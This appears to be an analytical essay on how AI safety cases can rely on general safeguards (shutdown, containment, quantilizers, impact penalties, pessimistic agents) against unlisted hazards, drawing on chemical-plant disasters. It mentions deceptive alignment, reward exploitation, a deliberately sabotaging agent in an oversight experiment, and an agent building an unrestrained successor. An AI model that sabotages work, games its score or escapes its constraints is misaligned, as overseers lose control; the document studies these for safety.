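# General safeguards against hazards nobody has identified

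## Why a safety case may lean on general safeguards instead of a complete hazard list

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and other industries such as railways, offshore oil, aerospace and defence also use it. These industries had traditionally assured safety by complying with fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules did not encourage developers to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case must set out that examination, stating its scope (the conditions under which the argument holds), the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them and the evidence for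 those arguments. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), have included safety cases in their safety policies.

A safety case normally starts from a list of the system's hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as high voltage or a pathogen. Making this list is called hazard enumeration, and it allows someone to analyse and control each hazard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also draw on the safety standards to define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. AI developers tend to speak of "threat models", which Feakins and colleagues consider much the same as hazardous events.

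Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case that depends heavily on its hazard list. It covers an AI model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the system could not cause such an event even if it tried. To support this, the developer consults experts on which capabilities would be dangerous enough to count as red lines, tests the system against each, and reports that it crosses none. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would suffice. Crossing no red line means low risk only if the red lines cover every route to a thousand deaths.

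Let p₁ to pₙ be the yearly probabilities of catastrophe through each of the n listed routes, and let u be the yearly probability through any route that nobody listed. The total yearly probability is at most p₁ + … + pₙ + u. Testing and targeted controls can reduce p₁ to pₙ, but if u alone is above one in ten million, the objective fails however good the tests were.

An unidentified hazard is one missing from the hazard list because nobody thought of it or recognised it. A general safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm even when nobody knows which hazard will cause it, such as a limit on what the system can do, restricted access, containment, shutdown or rollback. General safeguards appeal to the writer of a safety case because they might reduce u.

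### How a long list stays incomplete

Engineers have well-tried methods for listing hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process. This gives deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure", and the team works out what would cause each one and what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst asks how each part of a system can fail. In fishbone analysis, the analyst works back from a bad outcome to its possible causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods and concludes that frontier AI can strain them, because engineers developed them for bounded, deterministic systems.

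The guideword "more" makes sense for flow in a pipe because the pipe's designer specified a flow. Guidewords are harder to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer has specified very little about what people will do with it, so there is hardly any design intent to deviate from.

Several research groups maintain taxonomies of AI risks, and a team that works through one will have fewer blind spots. But Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work by Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy without empirical data behind it can give a misleading sense of completeness. Databases of AI incidents cover only incidents that have already happened, and many depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent whatever drew public attention. Developers also often assess a model early in its life, while many of the harms appear only after other companies have built it into products.

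People also look for some kinds of hazard more than others. Ziosi and colleagues find that many AI companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and what it tends to do. They cover its affordances less systematically, meaning the tools, files, networks or payment accounts it can act on in its setting. A hazard list compiled that way could have hundreds of entries and still include few hazards related to deployment.

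One can always make a hazard list complete by adding a vague entry such as "everything else", but nobody can test for that entry or assign an engineer to control it. Engineers can act on specific entries, but these leave gaps between them. Ziosi and colleagues class identifying unknown risks and unprecedented events as open problems.

### Risk, uncertainty and lifeboats

Engineers in older fields face the same gap, and their habits show what they expect a general safeguard to do. The Swedish philosopher of technology Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains those habits with a distinction from decision theory. In a decision under risk, the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, as at a roulette table. In a decision under uncertainty they are unknown, or known too imprecisely, as in a choice between two dinner parties. Hansson counts as uncertainty also the cases where the possible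 outcomes themselves are unknown, and unidentified hazards belong there. (This is a narrower sense of "risk" than probability combined with severity.)

Strictly speaking, almost no decision outside a casino is a decision under risk, meaning one where the probabilities are known. An engineer may have a good failure rate for a component and still be unsure that it applies in the new design. Other things have no meaningful rate. Hansson's examples are how people will behave around a new machine, how new materials or complex software will unexpectedly fail, and types of failure that nobody could foresee. Probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chances of accidents numerically, deals poorly with these. Analysts also can't easily adjust the result for the possibility that their calculation is wrong.

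So engineers add protection that the calculation does not call for. They use safety factors, which make a structure stronger than its expected load requires, and they put barriers in series. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with bentonite clay, and places both in deep rock chosen to slow any leak to the surface. The full series is unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis. It is justified because the copper may fail for some reason missing from the calculations, and the clay may then still hold.

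Hansson also uses the example of the *Titanic*, whose hull was divided into sixteen watertight compartments, of which four could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. The analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

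The argument is persuasive as a case for lifeboats, but it gives little guidance on how many are enough. The calculation may still be wrong after the lifeboats are installed, so the same reasoning would support a second set, and a third. Hansson relies on the engineer's responsible judgement, which calculation can support but never replace. That may be right, but it leaves a reviewer without a test to apply.

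### Four positions on what to do about the gap

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case against relying on prediction in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He used "anticipation" to mean predicting and preventing dangers, and "resilience" to mean the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Anticipation suits dangers that people can predict and know how to counter. For other dangers, Wildavsky preferred resilience, because most of the dangers people guess at never arrive, and the resources used to guard against them are no longer available for the one that does. He also thought that societies find out what is safe largely by trial and error, so forbidding every trial that might go wrong removes a source of safety.

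Whether society can rely on resilience depends on how bad an error can be. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, gives an example that fits Wildavsky's view but also shows its limit. People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt. Many died, but society could bear the loss because no car crash ends a civilisation. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. They deny that the harm from frontier AI has any such upper limit, and resilience requires that some people survive to recover.

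Feakins and colleagues, by contrast, come from safety assurance, where the work always begins with scoping the system and identifying its hazards. Engineers then eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk. On this view, developers may still restrict who can use a model, but they do so in response to a hazard they have identified. Feakins and colleagues criticize current AI safety cases because developers often test a finished model and argue from the absence of bad results. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that birdstrike tests are only one step in the safety argument.

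They have a good practical reason for identifying hazards first, since it is hard to say how strong a safeguard has to be without a hazard in view. But their worked example still has the gap. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it supports this by arguing that two hazardous events are under control. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. They offer the example only as an illustration and say it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. However many events were added, the safety case would still have to infer that there will be no catastrophe from the fact that the listed events are under control.

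Hansson treats listing hazards and general protection as complements. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collect 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sort them under inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They find that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of these methods easier to understand. In the earlier essay, Hansson argues that probabilistic analysis is an important tool for dangers that people can quantify, but that a designer who uses nothing else will drift towards caring only about those dangers. Safety factors and multiple barriers protect against both the dangers people can quantify and those they can't.

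Collman and colleagues apply a harsher test to the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compare the task to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines one can detect, getting better at detection, and avoiding the mines one cannot yet detect. Most of the companies tried to avoid known hazards and some had begun to improve detection, but provision for undetected hazards was "largely absent". OpenAI, for instance, promised in its 2023 framework to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge. Collman and colleagues reply that such a search is useful for identifying hazards but provides no protection until they are found. They want each developer to estimate the total risk it imposes, including risk from unidentified hazards, and to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits.

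None of the four says that developers should skip the list, and Collman and colleagues would agree with Feakins and colleagues about starting there. The disagreement is over u. Hansson holds that some eventualities have no meaningful probability, and distrusts a process that considers only those that have one. Collman and colleagues still insist on a number. They would accept a statement such as "a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways we have not anticipated", because a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions, and even a rough guess is more informative than none. They are right that a decision to deploy implies some view of u, whether or not anyone writes it down. But Hansson's worry remains, because readers may forget that a number is a guess once it is in a table beside measured failure rates.

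### Anthropic's attempt to argue for completeness

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, is an unusually clear example of a developer committing to show that its list of hazards has no major gaps. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make weapons of mass destruction. To keep a new model under its existing safeguards after a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. This included making a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and that "there does not exist a threat model that we are not evaluating" with a substantial amount of risk.

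If Anthropic could not make the showing, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold and apply stronger protections. Some of these were fairly general, such as guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, which helps no matter what the thief plans to do with them. But the protections for deployment had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which assumes that someone has already identified the capability.

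Collman and colleagues found a counterexample in a footnote of the same document, where Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models but left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. This counts against the claim, though persuasion is not an unidentified hazard, since Anthropic had identified it but could not yet estimate how large the risk was. Their second, more fundamental objection is that the commitment concerned each unevaluated threat model separately and did not cover all of them together. If there were a thousand unlisted routes to catastrophe, independent of one another and each with a probability of one in ten thousand, no single route would look substantial, but the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

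The policy no longer contains this commitment. Anthropic issued what it calls a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, and under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, the company is instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is to give the company's criteria for choosing threat models, analyse the risk that remains from each after mitigation, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

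This promise is more honest than the old one, since a company can state its criteria but can hardly prove that nothing lies outside them. It also comes closer to weighing total risk against benefit, as Collman and colleagues wanted. The policy still has two gaps. Anthropic undertakes to weigh "the identified risks" against the benefits, so the policy does not oblige it to count u. An unfavourable result also does not by itself oblige the company to stop. Its commitments to delay apply in scenarios defined by its competitors' positions, and outside those scenarios it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

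The old premise now appears in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose argument about misaligned AI (AI that acts on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings consists of eight claims. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Although the policy dropped the requirement, anyone who argues from a list of threats to a conclusion about overall safety still needs the premise, unless another part of the argument limits the harm from unlisted threats.

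A general safeguard is a candidate for that other part. A reviewer can ask what each safeguard limits and what someone must have foreseen for it to work. Lifeboats limit how many people die when a ship sinks, whether the cause is ice, fire or a bad weld, but they don't make sinking less likely. They also depend on foresight. Whoever fitted them assumed that a small boat could stay afloat in that sea, that rescuers would be close enough to reach it, and that the ship would sink slowly enough for people to board. If the ship capsizes in two minutes, they won't have time.

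## Working out which part of the risk a safeguard limits

To see what each of an AI system's safeguards limits, a reviewer can write down the harm that a fault does before someone stops the system:

expected harm = f × n × T × L + R

In the first term, f is the number of harmful events per use, n is the number of uses per day, T is the number of days until someone stops the system, and L is the average loss per event, counting only losses that someone can repair or compensate. The second term, R, is the expected loss from harm that nobody can undo.

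Irreversible harm needs a separate term because repeating it doesn't always add to the loss. Ten wrong payments cost about ten times as much as one, and the company can refund them all. But once an agent has published a confidential database, publishing it nine more times makes little difference, and nobody can unpublish it. If each use has a probability g of causing a one-off loss D, then R = [1 − (1 − g)^(nT)] × D. R is close to g × n × T × D while the overall chance of the loss is small, and it levels off at D. Stopping the system early still helps by preventing later uses from causing the loss, but no action after the loss reduces R.

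The formula multiplies averages, which is only correct if the factors are independent, and often they aren't. If a fault spoils one task in ten, people will probably notice it within hours, but a fault that spoils one in a million could run for a year. It is safer to calculate the product for a few imagined faults, some frequent and obvious and some rare and hard to see, than once for an average fault.

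### Six safeguards and one example

The table below shows which part of the formula each of six general safeguards limits. A capability ceiling limits what a system is able to do, regardless of what anyone asks or permits it to do. Containment uses physical or technical barriers to keep a system and its effects inside a defined space. With staged access, the developer releases the system to a few users or for a few uses first, then widens access step by step. Rollback returns files, accounts or the model itself to an earlier state. The last column, dependence on foresight, lists what each safeguard assumes about the kind, route or speed of harm.

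| Safeguard | What it can lower | Dependence on foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | f and R, if the harm requires the missing ability | Someone must guess which abilities the harm requires |
| Restricted affordances | L and R, sometimes f | Someone must know which tools, files and accounts can do damage, including in combination |
| Containment | L and R | Someone must have thought of the routes by which effects could get out |
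| Staged access | n, and through it R | The harm must show up among the first users, before access widens |
| Shutdown | T, and through it R | Someone must recognise the harm, and it must unfold more slowly than they respond |
| Rollback | L only | Someone must have saved the right state beforehand, and the damage must lie in that state |

Suppose an AI agent does 20,000 tasks a day for a company, and an unidentified fault causes harm in 1 task in 10,000. The company takes 5.1 days to stop the agent, including the time before anyone notices. The expected number of harmful events is 1/10,000 × 20,000 × 5.1 = 10.2. If each costs $1,000 on average, and all the harm can be repaired, the expected harm is $10,200.

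Shutdown reduces the 5.1 days that the agent keeps running. If the company could stop it within one day, it would expect two events instead of ten. Staged access reduces the 20,000 tasks a day, so a launch with a tenth of the tasks would mean about one event over the same 5.1 days. A restricted affordance, such as a $200 limit on any payment, reduces the $1,000 loss per event if the harm consists of payments. The expected total loss would then fall to $2,040. Rollback also reduces the loss per event. If it recovers 70% of each loss, the expected total is $3,060.

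The other two safeguards are harder to put numbers on. If the agent works on a copy of the company's files, damage to files stays in the copy until an employee merges it, but this form of containment doesn't limit the harm from bad advice that an employee follows. A capability ceiling could reduce the fault rate to zero if the fault requires the missing ability, but would otherwise leave it at 1 in 10,000. Nobody can know which of these cases applies to a fault that hasn't been found.

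None of the six safeguards reveals the fault rate. The example assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the writer of a real safety case doesn't know the rate. At 1 in 100 there would be 1,020 harmful events, and at 1 in a million about 0.1. Stopping the agent in one day cuts the harm by the same proportion in each case. So a safeguard of this kind can support a claim such as that the harm will be five times smaller than without it, but it can't by itself support a claim that the harm will be below $10,000.

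Testing can give an upper limit on the fault rate, f. A developer who runs 30,000 representative tasks and finds no harm can say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, since (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.05. But this assumes that the testers would have recognised the harm, which is doubtful for a hazard nobody has thought of. Alternatively, the writer can set f to 1, which assumes that every task does harm. With the $200 limit, the loss is then at most 20,000 × 5.1 × $200 = $20.4 million. This is far too high to be a forecast, but it is a proper bound (an upper limit, with the assumptions under which it holds), and it can be calculated without knowing the fault rate. It assumes that the payment limit holds, that the harm takes the form of payments and that the figure of 5.1 days is right.

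### Quantilizers

At least in theory, a safeguard can limit the fault rate itself without a list of harms. The approach addresses a problem with software that picks whichever action scores highest. If the score leaves out something important, the top action may well exploit the omission. A trading program, for example, might make money in a way that crashes the market. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI had announced in *New paper* (2015).

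A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches an ordinary maximiser limited to the actions in that distribution.

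Discarding everything outside the best fraction q multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Write P(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted range, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for any cost that is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [P(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted range

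The cost c can be anything, including a harm nobody has described, so the bound covers unlisted routes to catastrophe as well as listed ones.

If q = 0.01 and one action in a million in the trusted range is catastrophic, the bound is 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000 per action. With a million equally likely actions, the cut keeps the 10,000 that score highest. If the single catastrophic action is among them, it has a one in 10,000 chance of being picked. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a similar example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very probably fine even though nobody has inspected any apple.

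*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy can guarantee more under these conditions. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted range does, all the hidden harm might come from that action. If it takes an action outside that range, the harm has no bound.

The guarantee covers only one action. After N actions the bound on the chance of catastrophe is N/10,000, so after 10,000 actions it is 100% and no longer limits the risk. If the actions were independent and each carried the full one in 10,000 chance, the actual chance by then would be about 63%. The agent in the example, at one action per task, would reach 10,000 actions in half a day.

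The risk can increase more when a catastrophe requires a combination of actions. Suppose it requires two steps, each of which a human takes one time in a thousand, so that the pair has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately could take each with probability one in ten and both with probability one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes that the costs are independent, and the two-step catastrophe violates that assumption.

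A reviewer should also check that the baseline measures harm without subtracting benefits. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be both very good and very bad. Unnoticed benefits may then cancel unnoticed harms, so that the trusted range looks fine on average, but a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks have hidden effects of both kinds, and that plain imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee.

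Carey's experiments are small and give mixed support for quantilizers. They used altered versions of three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), each with a score that an agent could exploit. In all three, the pure maximisers exploited the score and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

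Lost performance is also developers' main objection. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considers agents that optimise less strongly and expects them to lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard, because the restriction applies to everything the agent plans. With quantilizers, for example, a larger q tightens the bound but makes the agent's performance more ordinary.

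### Why the trusted range must itself be safe

The factor 1/q multiplies whatever danger the trusted range already contains. If one action in a thousand in that range is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten chance of choosing a catastrophic action. A baseline as low as one in a million is hard to establish, because 95% confidence would require about three million observed actions without a catastrophe, by the same arithmetic as for the 30,000 clean tests.

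The trusted range also has to be safe in the setting where the system will use it. Selling shares is ordinary for a trader, but thousands of copies of one program, all choosing from the same best 1% of ordinary trades, may sell at the same moment. Records of individual human traders would not have shown this danger. The trusted range therefore depends on foresight too, because someone has to judge whether the conditions that made those actions safe still hold.

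Developers rarely have the trusted range itself, only a model trained to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied what goes wrong when developers rely on the imitation. Chatbot developers commonly train a model to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting away from an earlier model that only predicts text. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

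In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions the human would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. An optimiser can then choose those actions while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, the penalty for departing from it can be safely loosened only extremely slowly as training data grows. They also trained a real language model with such a penalty and found bad though not catastrophic behaviour that fits the theory.

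Replacing the human with an imitator would also weaken a quantilizer's bound. If the human would never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 built on the imitator could take it one time in ten.

In best-of-N sampling, a method already used with language models, a developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. An answer with probability p appears among the N draws with probability at most N × p, so best-of-100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But this limit is relative to the language model, so someone still has to show that the risk from the model's own answers is low enough to be acceptable when multiplied by 100.

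### Penalising side effects

A different approach leaves the agent free to look for the best action but penalizes it for changing the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) seek a general definition of "low impact" that would keep a powerful AI from altering the world extensively even if someone gave it a dangerous goal. Such a penalty mainly affects L and R in the formula. The agent may still make mistakes, but they should be small and reversible.

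The difficulty is to measure impact without listing what matters. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), measure it by the situations that an agent could still bring about. An action that makes many of them unreachable, such as breaking something that nobody can mend, gets a high penalty. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), use goals instead of situations. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue, and for each one computes how well the agent could achieve it after the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

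penalty(a) = Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(do nothing)|

Here Vᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve auxiliary goal i. The agent maximises its main reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, where λ sets how cautious it is. The formula penalises change in either direction, so it counts both deleting an archive, which lowers the agent's ability to achieve many goals, and gaining administrator rights, which raises it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals lead to conservative behaviour, which is encouraging for a safeguard meant to work without a list of harms.

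The method still depends on foresight, because the penalty only registers harm that changes what the agent could do next. An agent that sends a patient's medical file to the wrong person can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty is close to zero unless one of the auxiliary goals happens to involve the patient's privacy. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an agent controlling a vehicle.

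*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies three practical limits of attainable utility preservation. The designer must compute the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati's version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. It also adjusts λ during use. After each action, someone records a loss between 0 and 1, and λ goes up if the loss exceeds a target rate α and down otherwise. They prove that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

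They tested this on 300 real software problems, using an agent they had told to sabotage about half of its most thorough solutions. Without oversight, 55% of the accepted solutions contained sabotage. With a target of 5%, 5.0% did, but the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 12% from always accepting the cautious default.

The rule is weak against unidentified hazards because it relies on recorded losses. If nobody recognises a harm, it is recorded as zero loss, and the rule makes the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati also note that a method which controls a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. At a 5% rate, the agent that does 20,000 tasks a day would do 1,000 harmful ones.

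### Agents that plan for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses rare catastrophes directly. It describes an agent that keeps many models of how the world might work, each weighted by how well it fits experience. The agent takes the most credible models until they cover a fraction β of the total weight, say 95%, and picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. If even that result is bad enough, or if a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act. The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

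The proof starts with any event that has never happened and would be a catastrophe. The true model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event first occurs, then predicts zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, no experience can distinguish the two models, so the twin keeps its weight relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore avoids the event, even though nobody described it to the agent or called it bad.

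The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the weight the agent initially gives the true model, and c is the twin's weight as a share of that. This covers the agent's whole lifetime, which is a great advantage over the quantilizer's bound per action. But the designer has to choose β without knowing c or w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. Events that take longer to describe would generally have a smaller c and need more pessimism still. So the designer doesn't have to say what the catastrophe is, but does have to guess how complicated it might be.

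Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, that the catastrophe is simple enough for the agent's models to compute, and that the mentor would never cause it. The agent as defined can only run with a very simple set of models.

Two later works improve on parts of this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) guarantees high reward in settings where some mistakes are permanent, for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and can ask a mentor for help. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows, so it is most informative for simple settings.

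*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design than the 2020 agent. Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats an enormous negative reward as possible. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, control passes to a mentor. The safety bound no longer depends on how complicated the environment is, but it does depend on how complicated the catastrophe is to recognise. The size of the negative reward has to double for each extra bit in the shortest program that could recognise the catastrophe, so a 100-bit program requires a size above 10³⁰. The limit on how often the mentor must step in for safety grows in proportion to that size, so it has little practical meaning for complicated events.

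Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the other problems. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would also avoid a beneficial result that no mentor could achieve. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a rough version of pessimism to language models. In best-of-N sampling, it subtracts a penalty for unusual answers from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring one. This works as long as the penalty is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. The method therefore depends on harmful answers looking unusual, but a wrong dosage in an otherwise ordinary paragraph of medical advice might look normal.

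## Removing or shrinking the source of harm in chemical and electrical engineering

Chemical and electrical engineers have long limited harm by reducing the amount of whatever causes it, which is a blunter method than those above. Chemical engineers call this inherently safer design. They try to remove or shrink a hazard before adding equipment and procedures to control what remains. This is the strongest precedent for general safeguards, because a small enough stock of a dangerous substance limits the harm however the substance escapes.

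### Flixborough

The idea grew out of an explosion on 1 June 1974 at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, which made a raw material for nylon. One section oxidised cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of reactors at 155°C and high pressure. Each pass converted only about 6% of the liquid, and the rest had to go through again. The plant therefore held a large amount of cyclohexane far above its normal boiling point, so any that escaped would vaporise at once.

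That spring the staff had found a crack in the fifth of the six reactors. They removed that reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry, nobody calculated whether the pipe assembly could withstand the forces on it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Two months later a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people and damaged 1,821 houses.

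The inquiry sat for 70 days and considered two rival accounts at length. It concluded that the temporary pipe had failed first, and rejected a theory about a smaller pipe nearby. An industrial chemist later suggested that water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden rise in pressure, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The size of the release is also uncertain. An IChemE summary puts it at 30 tonnes, while The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives 10 to 15 tonnes for the rapid release. But on any of these accounts, less cyclohexane in the plant would have meant a smaller explosion.

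A smaller stock would also have helped even if nobody had noticed that something was wrong. The Department of Employment inquiry found that witnesses saw and heard nothing unusual until, at most, two minutes before the explosion. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, notes that the people who designed and built the plant had not considered that a major disaster could happen instantaneously. A shutdown procedure would have required them to anticipate correctly how fast a disaster could develop.

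Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, drew the lesson in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he saw that the explosion was so devastating because the inefficient process required the plant to hold so much liquid. He wanted engineers to convert more of it on each pass so that plants could hold less. In a passage that the engineering magazine CEP (2012) reprints, he asked designers, who had usually accepted whatever quantity the design called for, to make a low inventory one of their aims. He did not want to ban large stocks. A designer can aim for a low inventory without first listing the ways a pipe might break.

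### Minimise, substitute, moderate, simplify

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, sorts the methods under these four verbs.

Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous material or energy. Sandia National Laboratories (2012), an American research centre, gives the example of a plant in Portugal that Dow Chemical bought. The plant used phosgene, a highly poisonous gas, to make an ingredient of polyurethane. Dow cut the largest single stock of hazardous material from 50 tonnes to 1. It also piped chlorine as a gas instead of a liquid, which cut the 7,500 kg of chlorine in the pipe by 90%. The whole project returned 46% on the investment, partly because maintenance became cheaper.

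Substitution means using a less dangerous material or reaction. Manufacturers of acrylate esters, which are used in paints and plastics, once made them from acetylene and carbon monoxide with a nickel carbonyl catalyst, which is toxic and may cause cancer. Most now start by oxidising propylene. This process is much safer, although propylene is flammable.

Moderating means using the same material in a milder form. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, which shortened the distance a dangerous cloud could travel downwind by a factor of up to ten.

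Simplifying removes equipment that can fail and steps that people can get wrong. A maker of methyl acetate, a solvent, replaced a reactor and nine columns with three columns, which removed many pumps, pipes and flanges that might have leaked. The solvent is as flammable as before, so simplification mostly lowers f, the number of harmful events per use in the last section's formula. Minimising and moderating lower L and R, the losses when something goes wrong. Substitution can eliminate the losses from the old substance but adds those from the new one, including any that nobody has discovered.

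### What a small stock guarantees

Minimising depends least on foresight, as the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India shows. Methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant. Flavell-While gives a death toll of 2,000, and other estimates are much higher. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, made in one step of the process and used up in a later one. Kletz points out in *Inherently Safer Plants* that storing intermediates is convenient but not essential. After Bhopal, many companies drastically cut their stocks.

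Let M be the quantity in a tank when a leak starts, r the rate at which more flows in, and t the time until someone stops the flow. Then

quantity released ≤ M + r × t

If a tank holds 1 tonne, half a tonne flows in per hour and the operators need two hours to stop it, at most 2 tonnes can escape. This limit holds whether the cause is a corroded pipe, a wrongly opened valve or sabotage. It assumes that nobody has overfilled the tank and that a second tank doesn't fail with the first. Two tonnes may still kill people, and to put a limit on deaths, someone has to know how poisonous the substance is, how far the wind could carry it and who lives within that distance.

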